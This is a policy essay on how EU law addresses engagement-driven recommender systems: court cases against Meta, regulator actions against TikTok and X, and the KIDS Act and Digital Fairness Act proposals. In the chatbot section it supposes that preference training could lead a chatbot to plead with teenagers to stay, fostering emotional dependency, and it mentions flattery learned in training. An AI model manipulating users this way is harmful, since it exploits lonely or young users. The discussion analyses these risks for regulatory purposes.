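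A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, but the ranked feed influenced which accounts they chose to follow. A user who opts out after ten years therefore still gets a feed partly shaped by the old objective. A right to opt out would do more for new users than for long-standing ones, but new users are the least likely to know that the option exists.

The Facebook experiment also allows a rough estimate of how much use a platform could lose by offering the option. If 5% of users chose a chronological feed and reacted as the participants did, total time on Facebook would fall by about 1%. If half of them chose it, total time would fall by about 10%. The law doesn't set the share of users who choose the feed, and it leaves the design of the switch to the platform, which loses money when people use it.

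### Bits of Freedom v. Meta

Meta already had a chronological option in Europe before anyone sued over it. According to Bits of Freedom (2025), the Dutch digital rights group that took the company to court, Meta hid the option behind a logo, and users who chose it lost direct access to features such as their messages. Facebook labelled it "Feeds". When users closed and reopened the app, it returned them to the profiled feed.

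Bits of Freedom and other European organizations complained to the Irish regulator in April 2025. After talks with Meta failed, Bits of Freedom asked the Amsterdam District Court for an urgent order ahead of the Dutch parliamentary election of October 29. According to Valentina Golunova's (2025) case note for the European Audiovisual Observatory, the court ruled on October 2 that Meta had breached Article 27, because the option of a feed without profiling was not directly and easily accessible in several parts of its apps. The court also held that resetting users' choice was a dark pattern under Article 25, because having to choose repeatedly wears people down.

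The ruling depended largely on what counts as a choice. Choosing the chronological feed requires a deliberate act, and the judges, whom Fabbri quotes, did not accept that a user deliberately revokes that choice by opening another section of the app. This seems right, because if opening Reels could cancel the setting, a platform could comply with Article 27 by offering a choice that lasted only until the user moved to another section.

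The court ordered Meta to preserve Dutch users' choices when they move around the apps or restart them, and to make the option directly accessible on the pages where it was missing. Each day of delay would cost Meta €100,000, up to a maximum of €5 million.

Meta said that it had already made substantial changes, according to Agence Europe's *Dutch courts require Meta to offer a news feed without a personalised algorithm*, and that the matter belonged to the Commission and European regulators, not to national courts. It also told the court that any order should lapse after the election, and that the changes would take six to twelve months. Fabbri concludes from these last two arguments that Meta did not intend to comply. That may be too strong, since lawyers often argue in the alternative. But Meta released the changes on January 6, 2026, about three months after the ruling, so it had at least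 greatly overestimated the time it needed.

Meta asked the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2025) to suspend the order until the end of January. The court suspended it until December 31, so the old design was still in place when Dutch voters went to the polls.

On March 10, 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) upheld the orders but did not decide what Articles 27 and 38 of the Digital Services Act mean. The judges note that Meta had withdrawn its objections to the finding that it broke the Act, and would contest that finding later in full proceedings. The remaining dispute was mostly about urgency and money. The court did reject one of Bits of Freedom's own complaints, that the small downward arrow beside "For you" on Instagram was too obscure. The judges thought that a downward arrow commonly signals a menu and that users could be expected to understand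 it.

The court doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million because Meta would have reached the old maximum too quickly for it to be much of an incentive. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. Even the new maximum is tiny for Meta. The $12 billion estimate above implies annual revenue of about $200 billion, or more than €100,000 every half minute. The penalty alone can't explain why Meta complied. Meta was presumably more worried about openly defying a court when it might also face larger European fines.

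Compliance was also hard to check, even though the order concerned a visible button. Meta told the court that about 4% of users would get the new design only in mid-March because of bugs. Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) describes months of testing in which different people saw different screens. An unexpected screen might have been caused by a bug, an A/B test or Meta not applying the order to that user. Outsiders who need months to check for a button have little hope of verifying a ranking weight the same way.

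By August 2026 Bits of Freedom believed that Meta was following all the orders, though they still disagreed about whether Meta had complied on time. Meta has appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which reviews points of law, not facts. Fabbri expects a ruling for Bits of Freedom to be influential across the EU, while a ruling for Meta could let it bring back the design that users in other member states still have.

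The regulators took longer. Coimisiún na Meán's *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram* (2026) announced formal investigations on May 5, 2026, 13 months after the complaint. The investigations concern whether users can easily reach and change the option, and whether the design manipulates users away from it. The main advantage of this slower route is that a finding against Meta could affect users far beyond the Netherlands.

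### The complaint about YouTube

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels association of digital rights groups, filed a similar complaint about YouTube with the Belgian regulator in March 2026. *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026) presents the results of EDRi's tests of the service that February. Users who want recommendations without profiling must switch off YouTube History, the record of what they have watched. This takes at least five steps on the website and seven in the Android app. Users see no mention of a feed without profiling on any of the screens, and one screen includes a warning that the change may limit personalized features across Google's services. Switching History back on takes two clicks, from a prompt that stays in the middle of the home page.

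EDRi argues that this breaks Article 27, because users can't reach the option directly and easily, and Article 25, because the design steers people back to profiling. It cites a Commission study in which vulnerable users made inconsistent choices 50.89% of the time when shown manipulative designs, compared with 47.24% for average users. EDRi stresses the difference between the groups, but its small size is more striking because it suggests that such designs work on nearly everyone.

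The argument under Article 38 is more open. When a user turns off their history, the home page goes blank, and recommendations appear only next to a video already playing. EDRi says the home page therefore lacks the option without profiling that the law requires for each recommender. Google could answer that an empty page recommends nothing, so it involves no profiling. EDRi's reading fits the text better, because Article 38 requires a version of the home page's recommender that works without profiling, and a blank page does not provide one.

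But EDRi's proposed remedy shows how far Article 38 is from regulating engagement. EDRi suggests filling the blank page with the videos that other users watched most in the past hour, day or week. Many people would find that more useful, but it would also bring back a feed of videos selected for how well they hold attention. For someone trying to watch less YouTube, the blank page may be the best design any of these companies offers. EDRi also asks for a switch next to the search bar that is independent of the watch history and keeps its setting across all of a user's devices, which would not have this drawback.

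The complaint asks the Belgian regulator to bring in the Commission, since Belgium can't itself enforce Article 38 against Google. The Commission also has broader powers to inspect recommenders and to demand that platforms reduce their risks. It has used these powers in its case against TikTok.

### How many people switch

Even regulators have few reliable figures on uptake. In August 2025, two years after Article 38 began to apply, the Commission invited bids for research on how often users change their recommender settings, including how often they switch to a feed without profiling. Fabbri, who reports the tender, leaves open whether people will use the control if they get it.

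Under Meta's old design, low use of the chronological feed would have been weak evidence that few people wanted it, because someone who opened Instagram ten times a day had to choose that feed ten times. High use could also mislead, because people may try a new option once out of curiosity and never use it again. The share of people still using the feed after a few months would therefore be more informative than the share who ever tried it.

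Since January 2026, the Dutch ruling has given Facebook and Instagram users in the Netherlands a visible option that remembers their choice, while users in neighboring Belgium have had the older design. If uptake of the feed without profiling is much higher among the Dutch, friction in the older design explains a good part of the difference. If uptake is low in both countries, most people probably prefer the ranked feed, or at least don't mind it enough to change a setting. Meta holds these figures, and approved researchers can request them under Article 40 of the Act.

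## The European Commission's case against TikTok's recommender

A platform can describe its recommender accurately and offer a feed without profiling while its main feed still maximizes engagement. The Digital Services Act also imposes systemic-risk duties, which don't mention engagement but could apply to the objective itself. The European Commission relied on these duties in February 2026 for its preliminary view that TikTok needs to adapt its recommender.

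### How a risk duty can reach the objective

Article 34 of *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022, copy from the EU's fundamental rights agency, FRA) requires very large platforms to assess the systemic risks that stem from the design, functioning or use of their services. They must do this at least once a year and before launching any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. One of the risks is "serious negative consequences to the person's physical and mental well-being", and platforms must consider whether their recommenders influence it. Article 35 requires them to reduce it with "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures, which can include changing the recommender.

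Suppose a video app maximizes watch time, and its own data shows many teenagers still watching at 2 a.m. on school nights. Under Article 34, the company must assess whether its recommender contributes to this. It might add a reminder to go to bed. If nearly everyone dismisses the reminder, it isn't effective, so under Article 35 the company must try something stronger. If weaker measures fail, the remaining option may be to change how the feed chooses videos. The law would then effectively require this company to change its recommender's objective, without a general ban on maximizing watch time.

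The duty covers harm to users, such as teenagers being awake at 2 a.m., so unlike a ban on a named metric, it still applies if the firm switches from optimizing watch time to optimizing retention. Its disadvantage is that the text doesn't specify how many teenagers must be affected before the firm is in breach.

The text is also stricter about children. As reproduced in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*, the duty covers "any actual or foreseeable negative effects" on the protection of minors, but it covers consequences for people's well-being in general only if they are serious. This may be one reason the Commission keeps focusing on minors.

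The Act's preamble mentions interface design that may stimulate behavioral addictions. Article 34 lists recommender design separately, and under *DSA Recital 94*, platforms should adjust that design where necessary, so it would not help TikTok much to argue that a ranking model isn't an interface. TikTok would do better to argue that nobody has shown that its design causes addiction rather than just heavy use.

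Nina Baranowska and Gianclaudio Malgieri point out in *Towards a Legal Concept of Digital Well-Being* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that the Act doesn't define well-being. They propose measuring how much time people spend, how far they lose control of that time and how intense the content is, then combining this with evidence of harm to autonomy, health or social participation. A regulator could then show that a design predictably undermines self-control for a meaningful share of users, without having to diagnose anyone with an addiction.

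### The findings of February 2026

The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok on February 19, 2024. According to Barhebréus's *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny*, the proceedings covered the recommender's "rabbit hole effect", age checks, minors' privacy, advertising and researchers' access to data.

A separate dispute that spring ended quickly. TikTok had launched the TikTok Lite app in France and Spain with a scheme that gave users points for watching videos, liking them and inviting friends. Users could exchange the points for vouchers. The Commission objected that TikTok had not submitted a risk assessment before the launch. TikTok withdrew the scheme from the EU and in August 2024 made a binding commitment not to bring it back. But TikTok could give up a new scheme in two countries much more easily than the design of its main feed.

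TikTok settled the advertising part of the main case with further binding commitments in December 2025. On February 6, 2026, the Commission announced preliminary findings on addictive design. Preliminary findings resemble a formal charge, and the company can respond to them before the Commission decides.

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the "highly personalised recommender system" as parts of that design. The Commission argues that TikTok constantly rewards people with new videos, which fuels the urge to keep scrolling and puts their brains into "autopilot mode". It alleges that TikTok failed to adequately assess how the design could harm users and disregarded how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it.

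These two indicators are awkward for any platform that maximizes engagement, because they are themselves measures of engagement. A product team testing a new notification may count extra app openings as a success, while the Commission treats frequent opening as a possible sign of compulsive use. If the Commission is right, a company that uses daily openings to decide which changes to launch will approve changes because they increase a warning sign of compulsive use.

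TikTok's safeguards were mainly screen time tools and parental controls. The Commission considers the screen time tools too easy to dismiss, and thinks the parental controls may fail because they require time and skill from parents. It concludes that TikTok needs to change "the basic design of its service", for instance by disabling infinite scroll over time, adding effective breaks (including at night) and adapting its recommender. The Commission did not specify how TikTok should adapt the recommender or what it should maximize.

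The Commission based these findings on TikTok's risk assessment reports, its internal data and documents, and its answers to several information requests. It also reviewed scientific research and interviewed experts, including specialists in behavioral addiction. The announcement doesn't mention any inspection of TikTok's offices or tests of the ranking model. The internal data remain confidential, so outsiders can't judge how strongly they support the charge.

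A TikTok spokesperson, whom Computer Weekly quotes, called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means.

### Rabbit holes

In July 2026 the Commission added preliminary findings on the protection of minors, and on November 6 it addressed rabbit holes, in which a feed draws someone into an ever narrower stream of videos. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach of Digital Services Act*, the more someone interacts with a type of video, the more of it the feed recommends. Any recommender that predicts engagement from past behavior will tend to do this. The Commission is concerned about endless videos on sadness, isolation or body image, each of which may be harmless alone.

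TikTok had already assessed the risk of rabbit holes, which it calls "Concentrated Content", in its 2025 report to the Commission. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines that assessment. TikTok accepts in the report that repeated viewing may harm well-being even when every video complies with its rules. But it puts rabbit holes in one broad category with extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges, and rates the category only as a whole, as medium-high risk before its safeguards and medium after them.

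TikTok's main safeguard, which it calls dispersion, uses models to avoid recommending a series of similar videos on certain themes. The report doesn't specify how much repetition TikTok allows. The limit matters because even one video in ten would allow 20 videos about sadness a day for someone who watches 200.

To show that its safeguards work, TikTok cites its removals of videos that break its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola objects that dispersion applies to videos that break no rules, so the removal figures can't show whether dispersion works. TikTok could presumably measure that directly by counting how many similar videos people see in a row.

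Dispersion seems to happen after scoring, like the last pass in an ordinary feed. If so, the model can still predict that sad videos will hold a particular teenager's attention, and the formula can still give them higher scores for it. TikTok might therefore satisfy the Commission with stricter dispersion, without changing the objective. This could help the teenager a good deal, but it would protect only against themes that TikTok had thought to list.

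*Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (Dittmer, 2026) describes tests by Amnesty International, where Dittmer works. In these tests, a child's account went from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones in under an hour, including some about suicidal thoughts. The tests show that the feed can do this, but not how often it happens to real children or which weights are responsible.

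Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reports that TikTok called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users direct control over what they see. By mid-November 2026, the Commission had announced no final decision or fine against TikTok and no commitments on addictive design.

### The case against Meta

The Commission reached similar preliminary findings about Instagram and Facebook on July 10, 2026, after investigating for just over two years. Its announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), is more explicit about objectives than the one on TikTok. The Commission alleges that Meta disregarded information about how "the optimisation of its different formats", such as reels and stories, could lead to compulsive use. It wants Meta to disable autoplay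 and infinite scroll by default and to make its recommender "less engagement-oriented".

This is probably the closest any European regulator has come to telling a platform what not to maximize, but the phrase is hard to turn into an instruction. If every term in the scoring formula from the first section rewarded engagement, Meta could halve all the weights and show people exactly the same feed, because the order of the posts wouldn't change. To change the feed, it would have to change the weights relative to one another, or add a term for something other than engagement, such as predicted answers to a survey about which posts people value.

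The Commission could avoid this difficulty by judging the results. Article 35 requires effective measures, so the Commission could check whether minors' use at night falls after Meta changes its recommender, whatever Meta did to the weights. A cosmetic change would be less likely to pass that test. However, a curfew could also reduce night-time use while leaving the daytime feed unchanged.

Platforms have a financial reason to resist any of these changes. Barhebréus notes that TikTok would have to protect its advertising revenue while redesigning the features that bring people back. Computer Weekly cites a reported revenue target of $186 billion for 2025, which appears to cover TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. At that level, the Act's maximum fine of 6% of revenue would be about $11 billion. If a platform earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU and a less engaging feed cut that portion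 by a tenth, it would lose 2% of its worldwide revenue each year. The maximum fine would equal three years of those losses, which is enough to matter if the platform expects a fine near the maximum.

### What the Commission can demand to see

The Commission has broad investigative powers. The table draws on the Act's text in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IV* and Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, and on *DSA decoded # 10*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields.

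| Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 40 | Ask a platform to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its recommender |
| 67 | Require information from the platform and others, with fines for misleading answers |
| 68 | Interview people who agree to it |
| 69 | Enter premises, copy records, and require access to algorithms and explanations of them |
| 72 | Order access to databases and algorithms, order the platform to keep documents, and appoint outside experts |

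On paper, these powers cover all the places where a firm can set an objective. The Commission can ask for the training data and the ranking weights. Article 40's reference to testing should also cover the A/B tests behind a launch decision, and probably the metric used to judge them. The Commission therefore doesn't have to infer the objective from the feed the way outside researchers do.

Understanding the answers takes expertise. Freshfields warns that technical documents about machine-learning systems are often hard to understand on their own. The Commission set up the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, a team of scientists within its research service, to help with this work. Freshfields also warns that requests must be necessary and respect trade secrets. Technical checks on a trained model raise further problems, which also arise under the EU's AI Act.

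Other evidence may not exist. A platform may never have run a year-long holdout experiment, and fear of an investigation may discourage it from running one. Dittmer considers the Act's dependence on firms' own risk reports one of its great weaknesses, because the regulator has to prove that a report is inadequate without clear standards for judging it. Article 34 partly addresses this, because failing to assess a risk is itself a breach. The Commission used this rule against TikTok and Meta, which surely knew how long minors used their apps at night.

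The Act also limits what platforms can discard or withhold from the Commission. Platforms must keep the documents supporting a risk assessment for at least three years, according to Prighter. They may remove confidential passages from the published report, but the Council of the EU's text of the Act requires them to send the Commission the complete version and their reasons for the cuts.

### The requests to X

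The Commission used several of these powers against X on January 17, 2025. It asked X to provide internal documents about its recommender and any recent changes to it by February 15. It ordered X to preserve documents about future changes to its recommender algorithms until the end of that year. It also asked for access to some of X's commercial APIs so that its staff could directly examine content moderation and how accounts go viral.

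The order to preserve documents suits X's system because it changes often, and an investigator with only the current weights would know nothing about the earlier ones. A dated record of each change, with the test results that led to it, would come much closer to revealing the objective. The Commission could also compare X's internal records with the code X has published.

The Commission has told the public little about what it learned. *The Role of Requests for Information in Governing Digital Platforms Under the Digital Services Act* (2025), which examines the case against X, calls enforcement "substantially opaque" because few documents on the methods, sources and results of investigations are public. The public has learned more about X's ranking weights from X than from the Commission. In December 2025 the Commission fined X £104 million, according to Computer Weekly, but the fine concerned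 X's verification badges, advertising archive and researchers' access to data, not its recommender. The next month the Commission extended its investigation to the new AI-based recommender X was introducing.

### Law, time and politics

TikTok and Meta may have a good legal defense. Julian Morgan argues in *Press-Release Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that an authority may punish a firm only if the rule was clear enough for the firm to know what it had to do. The Act doesn't define addictive design or mention infinite scroll or autoplay. The Commission could have issued guidelines on such risks under Article 35(3), as it did for minors under another article, but it has not. Morgan expects the lack of guidance to be decisive if the cases reach the EU's courts.

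His objection seems stronger against the remedies than against the charge about risk assessment. A company could reasonably say that it could not have foreseen a duty to switch off autoplay, but not that it needed guidelines to know that an assessment of children's well-being should consider how late they stay up.

Morgan sees the findings as the start of a negotiation. Article 71 lets a platform offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding, and both sides would avoid years in court. Such a deal would probably focus more on design features than on the recommender's objective. A commitment to turn autoplay off by default is easy to write and check, while a promise to rank less by engagement would need an agreed measure and continued access to Meta's or TikTok's data.

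Without a deal, the cases could take years. The Commission took almost two years to reach its first findings on TikTok's design. In its case against X, it issued a decision about 17 months after its preliminary findings. The same interval would put a decision on TikTok's addictive design in July 2027 and one on Meta's in December 2027, before any appeal. By then, the recommenders the Commission investigated may well have changed substantially.

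More staff would help. In 2025, between 100 and 200 people worked on enforcing the Act across about two dozen very large services. Platforms fund this supervision through an annual fee, but the Act caps each provider's total at 0.05% of its worldwide net income. A company with a profit of $10 billion pays at most $5 million, and one that makes a loss pays nothing, regardless of how much supervision it requires.

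The United States objects to the Act itself. Days before the February findings, the House Judiciary Committee published a report accusing the Commission of pressuring platforms to change their moderation rules worldwide, according to Computer Weekly. This censorship complaint applies poorly to infinite scroll and night-time use, because the Commission's objection to them doesn't depend on what the videos are about. An American jury also held Meta and YouTube liable for addictive features in March 2026. The censorship complaint is stronger against the findings on rabbit holes, which require the Commission to decide which lawful subjects are harmful in large amounts. Requiring TikTok to give less weight to watch time, regardless of subject, would be easier to defend as a design rule than limiting sad videos.

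## Europe's proposals on addictive design, from ranking signals to off switches

TikTok and Meta can argue that the Digital Services Act never specified which designs to avoid. The European Commission has been filling that gap since 2025, first with guidelines on minors and then with two bills. Some of the new provisions cover the data a recommender may use, and others cover a design's likely effects or particular features such as autoplay. The European Parliament has asked for a blunter ban on engagement-based recommenders for minors.

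### The 2025 guidelines on minors

Article 28 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms that minors can use, except small ones, to give minors a high level of privacy, safety and security. A platform that bans minors in its terms still has this duty if it does nothing effective to keep them out. The duty is vague. Dreyer notes in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, a commentary from the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, that its meaning became clearer only when the Commission issued guidelines in the summer of 2025.

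The European Commission's *Guidelines on measures to ensure a high level of privacy* (2025) distinguish between implicit and explicit signals in recommender systems. Platforms infer preferences from implicit signals, such as viewing time or click-through rates. Users give explicit signals deliberately, for example by choosing topics, answering surveys or tapping "show me less". Under the guidelines, platforms should prioritize explicit signals for minors and rely on implicit ones "only after having assessed whether it is in the best interests of the minor". According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, no regulatory framework had made this distinction before.

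This preference exists because behavior is ambiguous. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, gives the example of someone who spends two weeks reading about an illness because a friend is being tested for it. The feed may keep showing material about the illness even after the friend turns out to be fine. People also finish videos out of fear or to check whether a claim is true, and watch time alone can't reliably distinguish these reasons from enjoyment.

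A like falls between the two definitions. It deliberately indicates a preference, so a platform could plausibly call it explicit. A furious comment is also deliberate, but it hardly shows that the user wants more of the same. The classification matters a great deal commercially, because a platform that could count likes, shares and comments as explicit signals would keep most of an ordinary engagement formula.

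Platforms carry out the best-interests assessment themselves. An honest assessment could sometimes favor implicit signals. If a 13-year-old skips every video about dieting, a feed that adjusts to this will serve her better than one that changes only when she fills in a form. But a less honest platform could claim that all personalization helps minors find relevant videos. The guidelines ask platforms to define any such use of implicit signals clearly and limit it with safeguards, so a regulator should at least be able to request a document describing it.

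The Commission also briefly addresses objectives. It says platforms should consider minors' needs when defining "the objectives, parameters and evaluation strategies" of their recommenders, and should prioritize metrics related to accuracy, diversity, inclusivity and fairness. This covers more of the system than the Act's transparency duty does. But the Commission doesn't say what the recommenders should be accurate about, which is an odd omission because a model that precisely predicts watch time is also accurate.

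A separate passage tells platforms not to expose minors to persuasive features "aimed predominantly at engagement" that may lead to overuse or compulsive habits. Its examples include indefinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications timed to regain attention and virtual rewards for repeated actions.

The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission has committed to using them as a benchmark when it applies Article 28, so a platform that ignores them takes a risk. Following all of them doesn't guarantee compliance, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the article authoritatively. The European Commission (2026) told Parliament that it planned to evaluate the guidelines that year.

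### What Parliament asked for

On November 26, 2025, the European Parliament adopted the resolution *Protection of minors online* (2025) by 483 votes to 82, with 86 abstentions. Parliament thought the guidelines could do more about engagement-based recommendations. It called for a law that would "ban engagement-based recommender algorithms for minors", ban the most harmful addictive practices and, where appropriate, disable other addictive features by default for minors. The resolution is only a request, because the Commission is the institution that proposes EU laws.

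Parliament also asked the Commission to ensure that social media and video platforms do not recommend content to minors on the basis of profiling. Combined with the requested ban on engagement-based ranking, this would leave platforms with little beyond newest-first feeds, editors' selections and search. The ranking ban would rule out feeds of the most popular videos, and the profiling ban could rule out feeds built from explicit signals, such as a teenager's survey answers, which the Commission had just asked platforms to prioritize.

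A panel of experts on child safety made a narrower recommendation before the Commission wrote its bill. According to Tech Policy Press' *Europe wants platforms to prove they are safe for children*, the panel wanted binding rules to remove or disable by default several features, including "personalized recommendation systems tuned for maximum engagement". This wording defines the systems by their objective, so a regulator would have to examine ranking weights and launch metrics to find out what a company had tuned its system for.

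### The KIDS Act

The European Commission published its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* (short for Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy) on September 17, 2026. Most coverage concerned its age limit, which would bar children younger than 15 from opening their own accounts on social networks and video platforms that pose certain risks. Parents could set up restricted accounts for 13- and 14-year-olds, with a limit of one hour a day. But Dreyer points out that the age limit is a small part of the draft, whose more than 40 articles deal almost entirely with how companies design services rather than what people post on them.

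Article 9 covers addictive design. As Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*, summarizes it, companies must not design or operate social media and video platforms in ways that are intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors. The article identifies several such designs:

- autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks
- notifications designed to pull minors back
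- rewards for posting or livestreaming
- mechanisms that make users return regularly or lose benefits

The word "likely" matters most because it would let a regulator act without finding an incriminating email or waiting until a design had harmed someone.

*EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts* (Rijo, 2026) describes the main requirements for recommenders in Article 10. Companies would have to design suggestions and optimization for minors so that they don't exploit minors' vulnerability or attention. Explicit preferences would get "priority and primary weight". Recommendations based on implicit engagement signals from a minor's behavior would be off by default, and recommenders could not use personal data from outside the service. Platforms would also have to protect minors from suggested content that becomes risky through repetition, which is the Commission's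 concern about TikTok's rabbit holes.

Article 10 is stricter than the guidelines, which allow implicit signals after a best-interests assessment. It would also settle, for minors, a question Trattner raises about the controls Meta introduced on Facebook in October 2026. Those controls let users describe what they want in their own words, but Meta combines the instructions with its existing signals. If a teenager asks for fewer celebrity videos and then watches three to the end, Article 10 would require the platform to follow the request.

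The phrase "primary weight" is imprecise. If a score contains one explicit term with a weight of 2 and ten implicit terms with a weight of 1 each, the explicit term has the largest weight, but the implicit terms together can easily outweigh it. This can't happen while the implicit signals are off, but "by default" suggests that somebody may be able to turn them on, and a platform that earns money from longer sessions has an incentive to suggest it. Under the 2025 guidelines, platforms should present such options neutrally and not entice minors to weaken their settings. A similar rule would be worth having in the Act itself.

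Article 10 also requires evaluation metrics that capture quality, safety and mental-health outcomes. This comes closer to regulating the launch metric than the Digital Services Act's rules on transparency or feeds without profiling do. But a company could add these metrics to its reports and keep basing launch decisions on the old ones. If a change raises daily minutes by 3% and lowers the share of teenagers who call their time well spent from 60% to 58%, a duty to measure both doesn't determine whether the company should launch it.

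Enforcement against social media and video platforms would go through the Digital Services Act, so the Commission could use its existing powers to demand documents and inspect algorithms. Rijo reports that large platforms would have to file audited compliance plans within 30 days. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said that the bill reverses the burden of proof, so that "it is for platforms to show they are safe by design". That would ease one of the problems in the cases against TikTok and Meta, where the Commission has to show that a company's own risk assessment was inadequate.

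The age limit of 15 applies only to services with at least one risky characteristic, such as a recommender based on profiling or an interface that enables uninterrupted consumption. In principle, a company could keep its 14-year-old users by removing all such characteristics, but Dreyer says every large platform has at least one, so the limit covers them all. The Commission could add characteristics to the list without a new law, which partly answers the complaint that lists of techniques go out of date.

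The design duties also apply to every user unless the company has established through an age check that the user is over 18. An adult who wants a feed based on stated preferences might therefore get one by declining to prove her age. The duties would then unintentionally work much like a right for all users to choose such a feed, although platforms would surely encourage adults to complete the check.

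### Chatbots and emotional dependency

Article 14 applies to AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use. Their providers would have to avoid features and behaviors that simulate interpersonal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. Providers would have to assess the risks before deployment and, unless they are small, keep monitoring afterwards.

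By default, a chatbot also couldn't use information from a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. Memory makes a companion feel like someone who knows the user, so this limit should weaken attachment. Roeingh gives the counterexample of a child who mentioned suicidal thoughts the evening before. The safety exception covers that case, but presumably the company would have to keep the conversations and decide when the exception applies. A regulator would then have to check how the company uses the conversations it keeps.

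The more fundamental criticism is that Article 14 doesn't expressly address training. A model that is always agreeable and empathic can feel like a friend without calling itself one, and it can learn this manner from the answers its developers reward. If a company trains a chatbot on which of two answers teenage testers prefer, and they slightly prefer answers that sound sorry to see them go, then after enough rounds the chatbot pleads with users to stay, although nobody specified this. The chatbot has no streaks, badges or long-term memory, so a compliance officer who checks for those features would miss the pleading.

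The article covers "system behaviors" as well as design features, which narrows the gap. So the company would be responsible for the pleading whether it came from a written instruction or from training.

But the company could respond to the pleading with an instruction that forbids it and leave the reward unchanged. The next round of training would still favor whatever answers the testers liked, and another way to hold their attention might emerge. Regulators could reduce this risk by requiring the pre-deployment assessment to describe what the training rewarded. The bill would support that requirement more firmly if it mentioned training.

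Dependency is difficult to test for because it may develop over months of conversations that each look harmless, while a preference test lasts minutes. Roeingh suggests some warning signs, such as a chatbot that acts upset when a child leaves, presents itself as irreplaceable or pulls the child away from other people. Testers can check for those in scripted conversations, but it is harder to tell whether a lonely teenager who returns every evening is finding comfort or losing the habit of talking to anyone else. The answer may also differ between a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old using the same product.

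### The Digital Fairness Act's off switch

On November 11, 2026, the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer-protection bill that also covers adults. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) points out that this bill and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Earlier references, such as the mention of behavioral addictions in the Digital Services Act's preamble, could guide interpretation but imposed no duties.

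Article 17 of the bill lists addictive features, including AI interactions, and provides for an off switch. Article 29 is an anti-circumvention rule. In its impact assessment, the Commission rejected the stronger option of switching these features off by default for everyone.

Requiring platforms to turn a feature off by default can cost them much more revenue than requiring them to offer an off switch. Suppose autoplay accounts for six minutes of the hour that an average user spends on a video app each day. If the app must offer an off switch and 5% of users turn autoplay off, total viewing falls by 0.5%. If autoplay must start off and 30% of users turn it on, total viewing falls by 7%, or 14 times as much. A company could easily accept the first rule but would probably fight the second for years.

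The case against the stronger rule is reasonable. Autoplay is useful to someone who is cooking or listening to a long playlist, and most adults can decide for themselves whether they like it. In its 2025 resolution, Parliament accepted that some of these features help people find relevant and high-quality content, and it asked for off-by-default settings only for minors. Turning the features off by default for everyone would also bother many people who have no problem with them to help a smaller number who do.

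The people who most need an off switch may be the least likely to use it. Someone who can't stop watching at 1 a.m. is not in a good state to look for a settings menu. The switch can help only if he sets it the next morning and the app saves his choice. Meta's apps in the Netherlands did not save it until a court intervened.

EDRi found that YouTube's watch history was far easier to turn back on than to turn off. An autoplay switch with the same flaw would formally comply but change little. The lasting control that EDRi proposed for YouTube would be a sensible model for autoplay too.

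An anti-circumvention rule should catch the crudest substitutes for autoplay. If an app replaces autoplay with a "next" button that covers the screen and pulses until the user taps it, a regulator could argue that the button does the same job. The rule would probably miss gradual substitution, in which a product team keeps testing changes against daily viewing time and recovers the lost minutes through several changes, none of which replaces autoplay on its own.

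A user can switch off an AI chatbot's unprompted messages or its habit of ending every answer with a question. Flattery that the model learned in training is harder to switch off because it is spread through the chatbot's answers, and the company may have no separate component to disable.

### One video feed under four rules

The proposals are easier to compare on a single hypothetical case. A video app is deciding how to order three videos for a 15-year-old who has chosen guitar as her only topic.

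| Video | Her predicted watch time | Adults' average watch time | Chance she would call it worth watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guitar lesson | 40 seconds | 35 seconds | 70% |
| Feud between guitarists | 70 seconds | 80 seconds | 30% |
| Street fight | 90 seconds | 60 seconds | 20% |

A video app ranks one user's videos by how long it predicts she will watch them, so a street fight comes first and a guitar lesson last. The app plays the next video automatically, and its managers approve changes that raise daily viewing.

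Under a rule that prohibits only designs *intended* to encourage compulsive use, the app is probably safe. Its managers wanted more viewing, which is different from wanting compulsive use, and nobody chose to show a fight to a teenager. An internal memo about keeping teenagers hooked would make the app less safe, so a rule like this is hardest on companies whose employees put such things in writing.

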